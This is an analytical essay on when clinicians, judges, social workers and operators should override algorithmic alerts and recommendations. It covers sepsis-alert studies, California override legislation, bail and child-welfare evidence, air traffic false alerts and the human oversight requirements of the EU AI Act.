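3. The hospital's protocol prescribes the response, which may include a bedside check, blood tests, a call to a doctor, fluids or antibiotics.

The score only predicts risk. Hospital managers decide what staff must do about it when they choose the threshold and write the protocol, and they can require a modest response or an aggressive one for the same score.

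Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers, including Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that it performed poorly. One likely reason was that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it sometimes flagged patients whom doctors were already treating. A standard measure of performance is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

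Epic's second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The same measure was between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases in advance.

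| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Depending on the site, 74–87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis, compared with 86–93% for the first version. The alert thresholds also differed so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. A score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems.

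The number of alerts staff must check to find one case of sepsis also depends on the time allowed for the prediction to come true. It is four to eight if sepsis at any point during the stay counts, but 21 to 35 if only sepsis within 12 hours counts. A protocol that sends someone to the bedside for every alert will therefore waste much more work than one that puts the patient on a watch list.

It is also hard to decide which alerts were true. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and the patient's organs were failing. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as true. The researchers found that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four hospitals had already been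 using the first version, so the comparison cannot show how either model had affected doctors' habits.

Better predictions also do not guarantee better treatment. The 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths for a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It found that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the quick responses were not assigned at random. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, or well-staffed wards may have both responded faster and given better care.

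### The leukaemia patient at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described one of these alerts to the Wall Street Journal in June 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. The system flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she was sure this was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She knew that leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue, can raise the white blood cell count as an infection can, and so could lead to a false alert.

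Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the system flagged a patient. Beebe could depart from it only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood. The Journal reported that she was right about the alert.

University of California Health, which runs the medical centre, takes the general position that a clinician stays involved throughout and reviews what AI systems produce. This position does not address Beebe's case but is compatible with her account, in which she reviewed the alert and rejected it, but the rules did not let her act on her conclusion alone.

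Comparing the harms suggests that the rule was not a bad one, at least for a blood test. If 13% of alerts are true, as at Michigan, responding is worthwhile when missing sepsis does at least seven times as much harm as an unnecessary response. Drawing blood carries some risk of infection for a cancer patient and adds to the bill, but untreated sepsis can kill within days. Beebe could attribute the blood count to leukaemia, but leukaemia also weakens the body's defences, which made a real infection more likely. The captain at Mount Salak also had a plausible explanation for his warning, but Beebe's judgement deserved much more weight than his because she could examine her patient and had long experience of what sepsis looks like.

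The balance is different when the prescribed response is itself dangerous. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, objected when a sepsis alert called for fluids for a dialysis patient. Failing kidneys cannot remove a large volume of fluid quickly, and the excess can collect in the lungs. According to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care human nurses are pushing back*, the patient got a slow infusion only after a nearby doctor stepped in. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page lists the case as potential harm that a clinician's intervention averted. Hart did not need to know whether the alert was correct, because rapid fluids could have been the wrong treatment even if the patient had sepsis.

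Both accounts come from nurses who criticise hospital AI, and reporters had good reason to choose cases in which the nurse was right, so the accounts cannot show how often nurses who doubt an alert are mistaken. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports a survey by the union National Nurses United in which many members disagreed with AI-generated assessments of patients' risks. These nurses were not simply accepting the output, but someone would have to follow the patients to learn who was right.

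Beebe later told reporters that there were so many false alarms that it was hard to know when an alert was accurate. In 2023 her hospital introduced a chest-worn sensor in its bone marrow transplant unit, and Scientific American reports that nurses also found its frequent alerts hard to interpret. A nurse can use knowledge of leukaemia to question an alert only if she can find out, or guess, which measurement set it off.

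### The right to override

To have a right to override an alert, a clinician must be allowed to act on a different judgement and be able to do so without fear of punishment. California adopted a law on permission to override in 2026, but rejected one on protection from punishment.

The new law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement whenever an AI system's output informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that the law also bars providers from using AI for clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. Violations count as unprofessional conduct. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), the California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and hospital groups, health plans and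 technology companies opposed it. The California Hospital Association said of an earlier draft that clinicians already had full authority over decisions and that the ban would cover far too many useful tools.

Whether AB 1979 would have helped Beebe is uncertain. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the duty as protecting professionals acting "within their scope of practice". A hospital might argue that letting a doctor approve exceptions preserves independent judgement, even if the nurse cannot make them. Nuclear plants similarly require a licensed senior operator to approve certain departures, but that operator is normally in or near the control room. A nurse may have to find a busy doctor before the protocol's time limit expires.

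The second bill, AB 2575, would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who overrode AI output or relied on it. An early version also required hospitals to tell staff that they were allowed to override it. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill's author argues that health workers are pressured to defer to AI systems and may also be blamed when the systems are wrong. To address the blame, the bill would have barred developers and hospitals from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. Associations of both doctors and hospitals opposed it.

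Legislators later narrowed the ban to retaliation "based solely" on an override or on reliance, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted, and left clinicians' duty to meet the usual standard of care intact. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the "solely" test was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. These are serious objections, because an employer can nearly always name a second reason for disciplining someone, and some overrides really are negligent. But without such a law, clinicians still risk punishment for departing from procedure. A nurse who expects to be punished for a wrong override, but not for a needless blood test, will tend to follow alerts that she has good reason to doubt.

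U.S. senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, its main requirements are that hospitals permit timely overrides, train staff, set up a committee that includes workers and review how the AI performs. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US SB2997* listed no later action as of August 2026.

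Unions have made faster progress in contracts. In February 2026, after a 41-day strike, more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private New York hospitals won their first contractual safeguards on AI, according to NYSNA's *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, reports that the contract lets nurses use clinical judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation, but objects that it does not prevent AI from replacing nurses. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also secured AI protections.

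In 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, reached an agreement with unions representing 62,000 workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes a process that gives workers a say in everything from choosing problems to designing tools and training. Nurses who help write a sepsis protocol could include an exception for dialysis patients, so that nobody has to ask for one at the bedside. But they will not foresee every case, so such an agreement cannot replace a right to override.

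### Why hospitals seldom learn from overrides

Hospitals are unusually well placed to find out which departures help. At MetroHealth, the threshold in the 2026 study would have flagged more than 5,000 patients in just over a year, of whom about 1,100 developed sepsis. The outcome usually becomes clear within hours or days, and staff enter it in the same electronic record as the alert. A hospital could sort overrides by the reason given, such as leukaemia or dialysis, and see how those patients fared. It could then change the alert if overrides for a given reason were nearly always right, or train staff or ask for a second opinion if they were often wrong.

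Hospital logs can record a doctor's override of an alert as compliance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes doctors who apparently accepted a drug warning but then prescribed the same drug again. The researchers therefore treated an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that relied on its raw logs would underestimate how often doctors departed from the advice, and would leave some of those decisions out of any review.

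Patients' outcomes can also mislead, because they depend on treatment. The California committee's analysis of AB 2575 gives an example from a hospital that trained AI models on 15,000 pneumonia patients. One of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. Those patients had died less often than others, but only because doctors knew they were at high risk and gave them extra care. Sepsis alerts present the same problem. If a nurse follows an alert and the patient recovers, the antibiotics may have stopped an infection, or the patient may not have had one. Reviewers need to judge what staff could have known at the time as well as what happened afterwards.

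Monitor alarms are even harder to study because few hospitals record whether each one needed a response. Labelling them is a lot of work at 150 or more per patient per day. The annotation study offers a method for labelling alarms in large datasets. Without such labels, hospitals have often reduced the noise by making alarms quieter or widening the limits that set them off. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that wider limits make a monitor less sensitive to changes in the patient, and that hospitals have adopted them without follow-up data on safety. Fewer alarms may well help nurses, but a hospital cannot know how much safety it has lost, if any, unless it checks for missed emergencies.

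Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, although its weaknesses had been public for four years.

Clinicians also have to trust the people who collect the data. If managers use override records to discipline staff, nurses will stop overriding or choose whichever reason looks safest on the form. To prevent this, the federal bill restricts the sharing of data that identify the clinician. But if reviewers cannot tell one clinician from another, they cannot learn whose judgement is consistently good.

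The CONCERN warning score uses clinicians' judgement as data without waiting for them to override anything. It looks for signs in the record that staff are worried, such as unscheduled measurements. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, an interview about the study, reports that patients in a randomised trial had significantly lower mortality and less sepsis when their care teams had the score. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of benefit than the TREWS results. The trial also suggests that software can detect part of a nurse's expertise from her actions, even when she could not explain what had worried her. But the score depends on staff having time to act on their worries. If a hospital cut its nursing staff and the unscheduled checks stopped, the software could no longer detect nurses' concerns from the record.

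## When departures were right: the cases and measured overrides compared

Outside hospitals, most evidence about departures from procedure comes from single events. The table compares ten of these events, including one in which a Patriot crew followed its Army training.

| Case | What the operator knew | Corroboration | Time | Could the operator undo it? | Did others rely on compliance? | Result |
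|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov calls the alarm false (1983) | The system was new, and a real attack should be larger | Weak | 2–5 minutes | Yes, briefly | Partly | Right |
| Patriot crew fires on a Tornado, as trained (2003) | Little about false classifications | None that worked | About a minute | No | Not a departure | 2 dead |
| Iranian operator fires without approval, by Iran's account (2020) | An American attack was likely | Available, unused | Short | No | Yes | 176 dead |
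| Tupolev crew descends against its collision warning (2002) | The controller had ordered a descent | Misleading | Under a minute | Hardly | Yes | 71 dead |
| Sukhoi captain turns off the terrain warning (2012) | Terrain databases can contain errors | Available, unused | 38 seconds | Yes, for a few seconds | No | 45 dead |
| Qantas crew refuses to transfer fuel (2010) | The wing was leaking | Strong | Over an hour | Yes | No | All survived |
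| US Airways captain starts the auxiliary power unit early (2009) | The aircraft would need electricity | Engine instruments | 3½ minutes | Yes | No | All survived |
| Three Mile Island crew dismisses a hot drain pipe (1979) | A valve had been leaking for some time | Available, misread | Over two hours | Yes | No | Half the core melted |
| Seven simulator crews skip emergency cooling (1994) | They had caused the pressure drop themselves | Available, not always used | Minutes | Yes | No | Five right, two wrong |
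| Nevada nurse objects to fluids for a dialysis patient | Failing kidneys cannot clear fluid quickly | The patient's condition | Not reported | Yes | No | Probably prevented harm |

In most of the departures that ended well, the operator could reverse the decision, and nobody else was relying on the prescribed response. The Qantas crew, for example, could have transferred the fuel later. By contrast, the Boeing's crew at Überlingen was relying on the Tupolev to climb, and the Iranian operator could not recall a missile after launching it.

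But the Sukhoi captain and the Three Mile Island crew could also have reversed their decisions, and they had evidence in front of them that those decisions were wrong. The equipment faults they knew about could explain a warning but didn't show that it was false. The Qantas second officer had much better evidence, because he had seen fuel streaming from the wing.

Petrov does not fit this pattern well, since he was right despite poor corroboration. The simulator crews do not fit it either, since their results were mixed. The Patriot case counts against strict compliance, because two airmen would probably have lived if the crew had hesitated.

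### Remembered successes and recorded failures

Ten cases cannot show how often departures help, because nobody chose them at random. Journalists look for officers who averted a catastrophe, and accident investigators study only flights that went wrong. Most departures interest neither group. When a nurse ignores a true alarm and the patient recovers anyway, or correctly ignores a false one, there is usually nothing to report.

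Fame also makes lucky decisions look skilful. Suppose 1,000 officers each dismiss one alert from a system in which 99% of alerts are false. About 990 of them will be right, whatever their reasons. A journalist who interviews any of the 990 will probably hear a convincing account of good judgement, and the officer may sincerely believe it.

A good outcome therefore does not prove that the decision was good. The five simulator crews that were right to skip the cooling reasoned no better than the two that were wrong. Sensible decisions can also end badly. Anyone who fills in a table like the one above already knows the results, which makes it tempting to call a check thorough if everyone survived and careless if people died.

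Researchers can avoid selection bias by studying every override in a system, good and bad. They then have to estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the system's output, which nobody can observe.

### The professor with a broken leg

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of his work, found that this conclusion had stood up extremely well.

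Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. We should ignore the formula, even if it has an excellent record. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, but anyone can verify one, and it will almost certainly keep the professor at home. The dialysis patient's failed kidneys were a fact of this kind.

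People also see broken legs that are not there. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Ten of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg, and an expert spots and corrects eight of them. If the expert also overrides the formula in 50 ordinary cases, where it is right about nine times in ten, all the overrides together correct about 13 errors and introduce about 45, and accuracy falls from 90% to about 87%. If the expert makes only five mistaken overrides, the gains slightly outweigh the losses. When both kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

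People may also adjust too little when they learn of a real broken leg. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to blend their own judgement with the algorithm's, relying on the algorithm too much when their own information was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. Someone who hears that the professor has broken a leg might lower the estimated chance of a cinema visit from 90% to 60%. That change is in the right direction, but it is too small to change the prediction that the professor will go.

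### A hotline with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff could tell when a system was wrong. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of the child being removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, though staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

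For some time the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what staff should have seen and compared it with what they did. The study covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

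| Score on the screen | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Marked mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Marked mandatory only because of the error | 57% |
| 11–15, and correct or too high | About 30% |
| 11–15, but too low | Almost 60% |

Staff were best at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports that should have been marked mandatory, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and even there they investigated more than half of the reports the tool had marked mandatory by mistake.

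The staff had the advantage of knowing what the caller had said, and they could look up the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The tool showed only a score, not its inputs, so nobody could see the false zeros. The staff seem to have corrected many individual decisions without discovering the fault.

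These results are encouraging, but they do not show that staff were better than a working algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an error as a difference from the properly calculated score, so a worker who read the original records and reached the same conclusion as that score would look skilled. Some evidence suggests that the decisions were good in themselves. When staff investigated a report with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency later offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But other employees of the same agency decided who got services, so this is not a fully independent test.

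### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

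Some judges simply prefer to release more people, which is not an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. They measured the share of defendants the judge released and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again.
2. They worked out whom the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk.
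3. They estimated how many of these people would have missed court or been arrested. This was the hard part, because a judge had detained some of them. The court assigned judges almost at random, so lenient judges, who released nearly everyone below a given score, showed how such defendants behaved when free.
4. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from the judge's. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

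On average the difference was 2.4 percentage points, or 15% more misconduct than the mean. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They had no more experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had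 been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, even though such a case, however vivid, is almost no evidence about the next defendant. In Meehl's terms, they too often treated something as a broken leg when it did not justify an override.

They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes, and they rarely heard from a prosecutor. They also could not learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, these are poor conditions for developing intuition, and unsurprisingly, experience made no visible difference.

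A court could not easily use these findings to restrict overrides to the best judges. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also calls the sample small and the evidence about the better judges suggestive.

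Overrides were harmful on average in some other professions too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that doctors mostly had no measurable justification for departing from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. Some evidence is more favourable to departures. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Perhaps they know when the guidelines don't apply, or they may just be more confident.

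How often people follow a recommendation is a poor guide to how much they trust it. In one trial that *Man and machine* describes, judges followed a bail tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but they would presumably have made many of the same decisions without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether a different score would have changed the decision on the same applicant. This measures the algorithm's influence but doesn't show who was right. An algorithm can also influence people without persuading them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges.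 A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if it goes wrong.

### A trial in which discretion worked

The best recent evidence for discretion comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 at another child-welfare agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to look at it or follow it.

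When the score was available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the comparison group. The teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups, so they must have chosen better which ones to investigate. They did not investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and think that the score, by summarising the family's past, let workers concentrate on recent changes. The gains were mostly in complicated cases, including ones where the team was unsure. Workers may also have considered whether an investigation would help the child, which a prediction of risk does not show.

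Hospital records are a better measure of harm than the Allegheny agency's own decisions. But workers in both groups of the trial had full discretion, so while it directly shows that the score helped them, it cannot directly show that they improved on the score. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm alone decided. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have fared and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. Their conclusion is plausible but requires more assumptions than the 21% figure.

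The difference from the bail study probably comes from the circumstances of the decisions rather than from social workers having better judgement than judges. The social workers had details of the current allegation that the algorithm did not use, and they discussed each case with colleagues. The judges mostly worked alone from a short report. They were also legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicted.

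### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Controllers have their own warning system, the conflict alert, which signals that two aircraft may come too close. The alert is often false or unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American centres handling aircraft en route were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

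In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding later. In a companion paper on a slightly different sample, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and colleagues also found that a higher rate of false alerts did not lead to more aircraft getting too close.

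The likely explanation is that the controllers could see the traffic for themselves. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they did not need it to know about the danger. Ignoring an alert is much safer for someone who is already watching the two aircraft than for someone who learns about them from the alert.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* separates two kinds of dependence on a warning system, compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms tend to weaken compliance, and misses tend to weaken reliance. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less. This is worrying because a controller who does not see a conflict coming has the most to gain from the alert.

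The study is reassuring about systems that are wrong roughly half the time, but it provides little evidence about much worse ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of a West African region, and experts judged all but two to be false. With so few true alerts, researchers could hardly measure whether controllers still respond to them properly.

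### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that people should have to follow procedures, because most overrides make decisions less accurate. The best evidence for this is the bail study, which found that even among experienced professionals, most would have done better by following a simple formula. Outpatient doctors' overrides of kidney warnings, which were mostly inappropriate, also support this reading. Its supporters can accept that a few people have real skill and still want a strict rule, because an organisation usually cannot identify them, and people who override badly are often just as confident.

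This argument is strong when people make the same kind of decision thousands of times, using a tested system that has most of the relevant information. It is weaker when the system may be faulty. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working as intended, whereas Petrov faced a satellite system that was counting reflections as missiles. A strict rule would also have required the Allegheny staff to act on false zeros. The kind of warning also matters, because hospital doctors were nearly always right to override warnings about duplicate drugs.

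Others argue that experts need discretion because nobody can write a procedure for every situation. The simulator crew that kept turning its pumps on and off could not have cooled the reactor by following the written steps. Discretion also limits shared errors. A fault in a mandatory system affects every similar case until someone finds it, whereas ten people using their own judgement will not all make the same mistake for the same reason. The child-protection trial adds evidence that professionals can use an algorithm well without obeying it.

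But a gap in the procedure does not mean the person on duty knows how to fill it. The evidence supports discretion where people have relevant information the system lacks, as the social workers did, but not a general right to act on a hunch. The bail judges show how much harm acting on a hunch can do. Discretion also does not repair the system; the Allegheny staff worked around a fault, but somebody still had to find and fix it.

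The evidence best supports the view that safety depends mainly on having other evidence to check a warning against and time to check it. NORAD's officers could compare the false attack warnings with satellite and radar data, controllers could see the aircraft, and the Allegheny staff had the original records. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no working way to check the warning and little time.

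Who is on duty also matters. The captain of the Sides and the crew of the Vincennes had much of the same evidence about the Iranian airliner and read it differently. In the bail study, judges with the same kind of report ranged from better than the algorithm to worse than chance. None of these studies varied expertise, time and corroboration separately, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. A reasonable guess is that an operator needs time and corroboration to have a chance of catching an error, and that whether they catch it then depends on skill.

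## Designing human oversight around expert departures

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly require a person to oversee an AI system and be able to overrule it, but that power does little good by itself. The Sukhoi captain was able to switch off his terrain warning, and did so just before the plane hit the mountain. Most of the bail judges were less accurate than the algorithm they could override. Overseers also need evidence that the system lacks and enough time to use it, and lawmakers have mostly left it to the organisations that run the systems to provide both.

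### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed duties on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and police forces use. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, override or reverse it, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm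 a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies whose high-risk AI is part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

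| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Necessary" competence and training | How much, on which faults, and who tests the result |
| Authority | Overseers can override the output | Whether a superior must approve, and whether an employer may punish a wrong override |
| Time | Nothing beyond "necessary support" | How many cases one person may have to check in an hour |
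| Automation bias | Providers enable overseers to stay aware of it | Whether awareness reduces it |
| Records | Deployers keep the system's logs for at least six months | Whether anyone compares overrides with outcomes |

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must clear in a day, which probably matters more. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists, but needs a trial to find out whether people press it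 at the right times.

The Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons is a single sentence from November 2024. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set any standard for the people who would exercise it.

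### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues gave a more exact answer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer has the means to change the outcome.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
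- **Self-control:** the overseer is in command of his or her own actions, and is not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly.

The Sacramento nurse who doubted a sepsis alert had epistemic access but not causal power, because she needed a doctor's approval to act on her doubts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but did not know how often the computer mistook aircraft for missiles. Fear of punishment can also interfere with an operator's intentions, as it nearly did in the reactor simulator, where the operator worried about getting into trouble.

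Epistemic access is the hardest condition to verify. The bail judges had all the power they needed and presumably meant well, but neither they nor the court could tell which of them were improving on the algorithm's accuracy. An organisation therefore has to measure whether its overseers know enough, because asking them is not enough to find out.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone, so the person must correct bad outputs without changing good ones. Synergy is rare.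 In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI.

Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into layers. Their example is a tool that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time. Developers monitor results across many scans and retrain the tool if its performance drifts. A compliance officer can insist on the retraining. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County seems to have had good real-time oversight but poor oversight of the system as a whole, since staff corrected many individual decisions while the database kept returning false zeros.

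The layers do not give an overseer more time. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear account of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, work that contributed something, and colleagues to consult. These are the preferences of a small group, and the approach they prefer may not catch the most errors. But their frustration still matters, because a bored overseer will gradually lose the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require.

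### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm even when everyone complies with them. He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and cannot reliably judge an algorithm's quality. The policies then legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and if the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

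Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. He does not want to remove people from decisions.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and in the randomised trial seem to have used their algorithms well, which is some reason to think the evidence is less bleak than he suggests. But both groups had information their algorithms lacked, so we can infer little from them about jobs in which the overseer sees only the system's output.

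Another reply is to accept most of the objection and design oversight with it in mind. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. They treat human oversight as one layer of a larger safety system that cannot address every risk. Laux has argued elsewhere for "institutionalised distrust" of the overseers themselves, with measures such as collective decisions and fixed terms.

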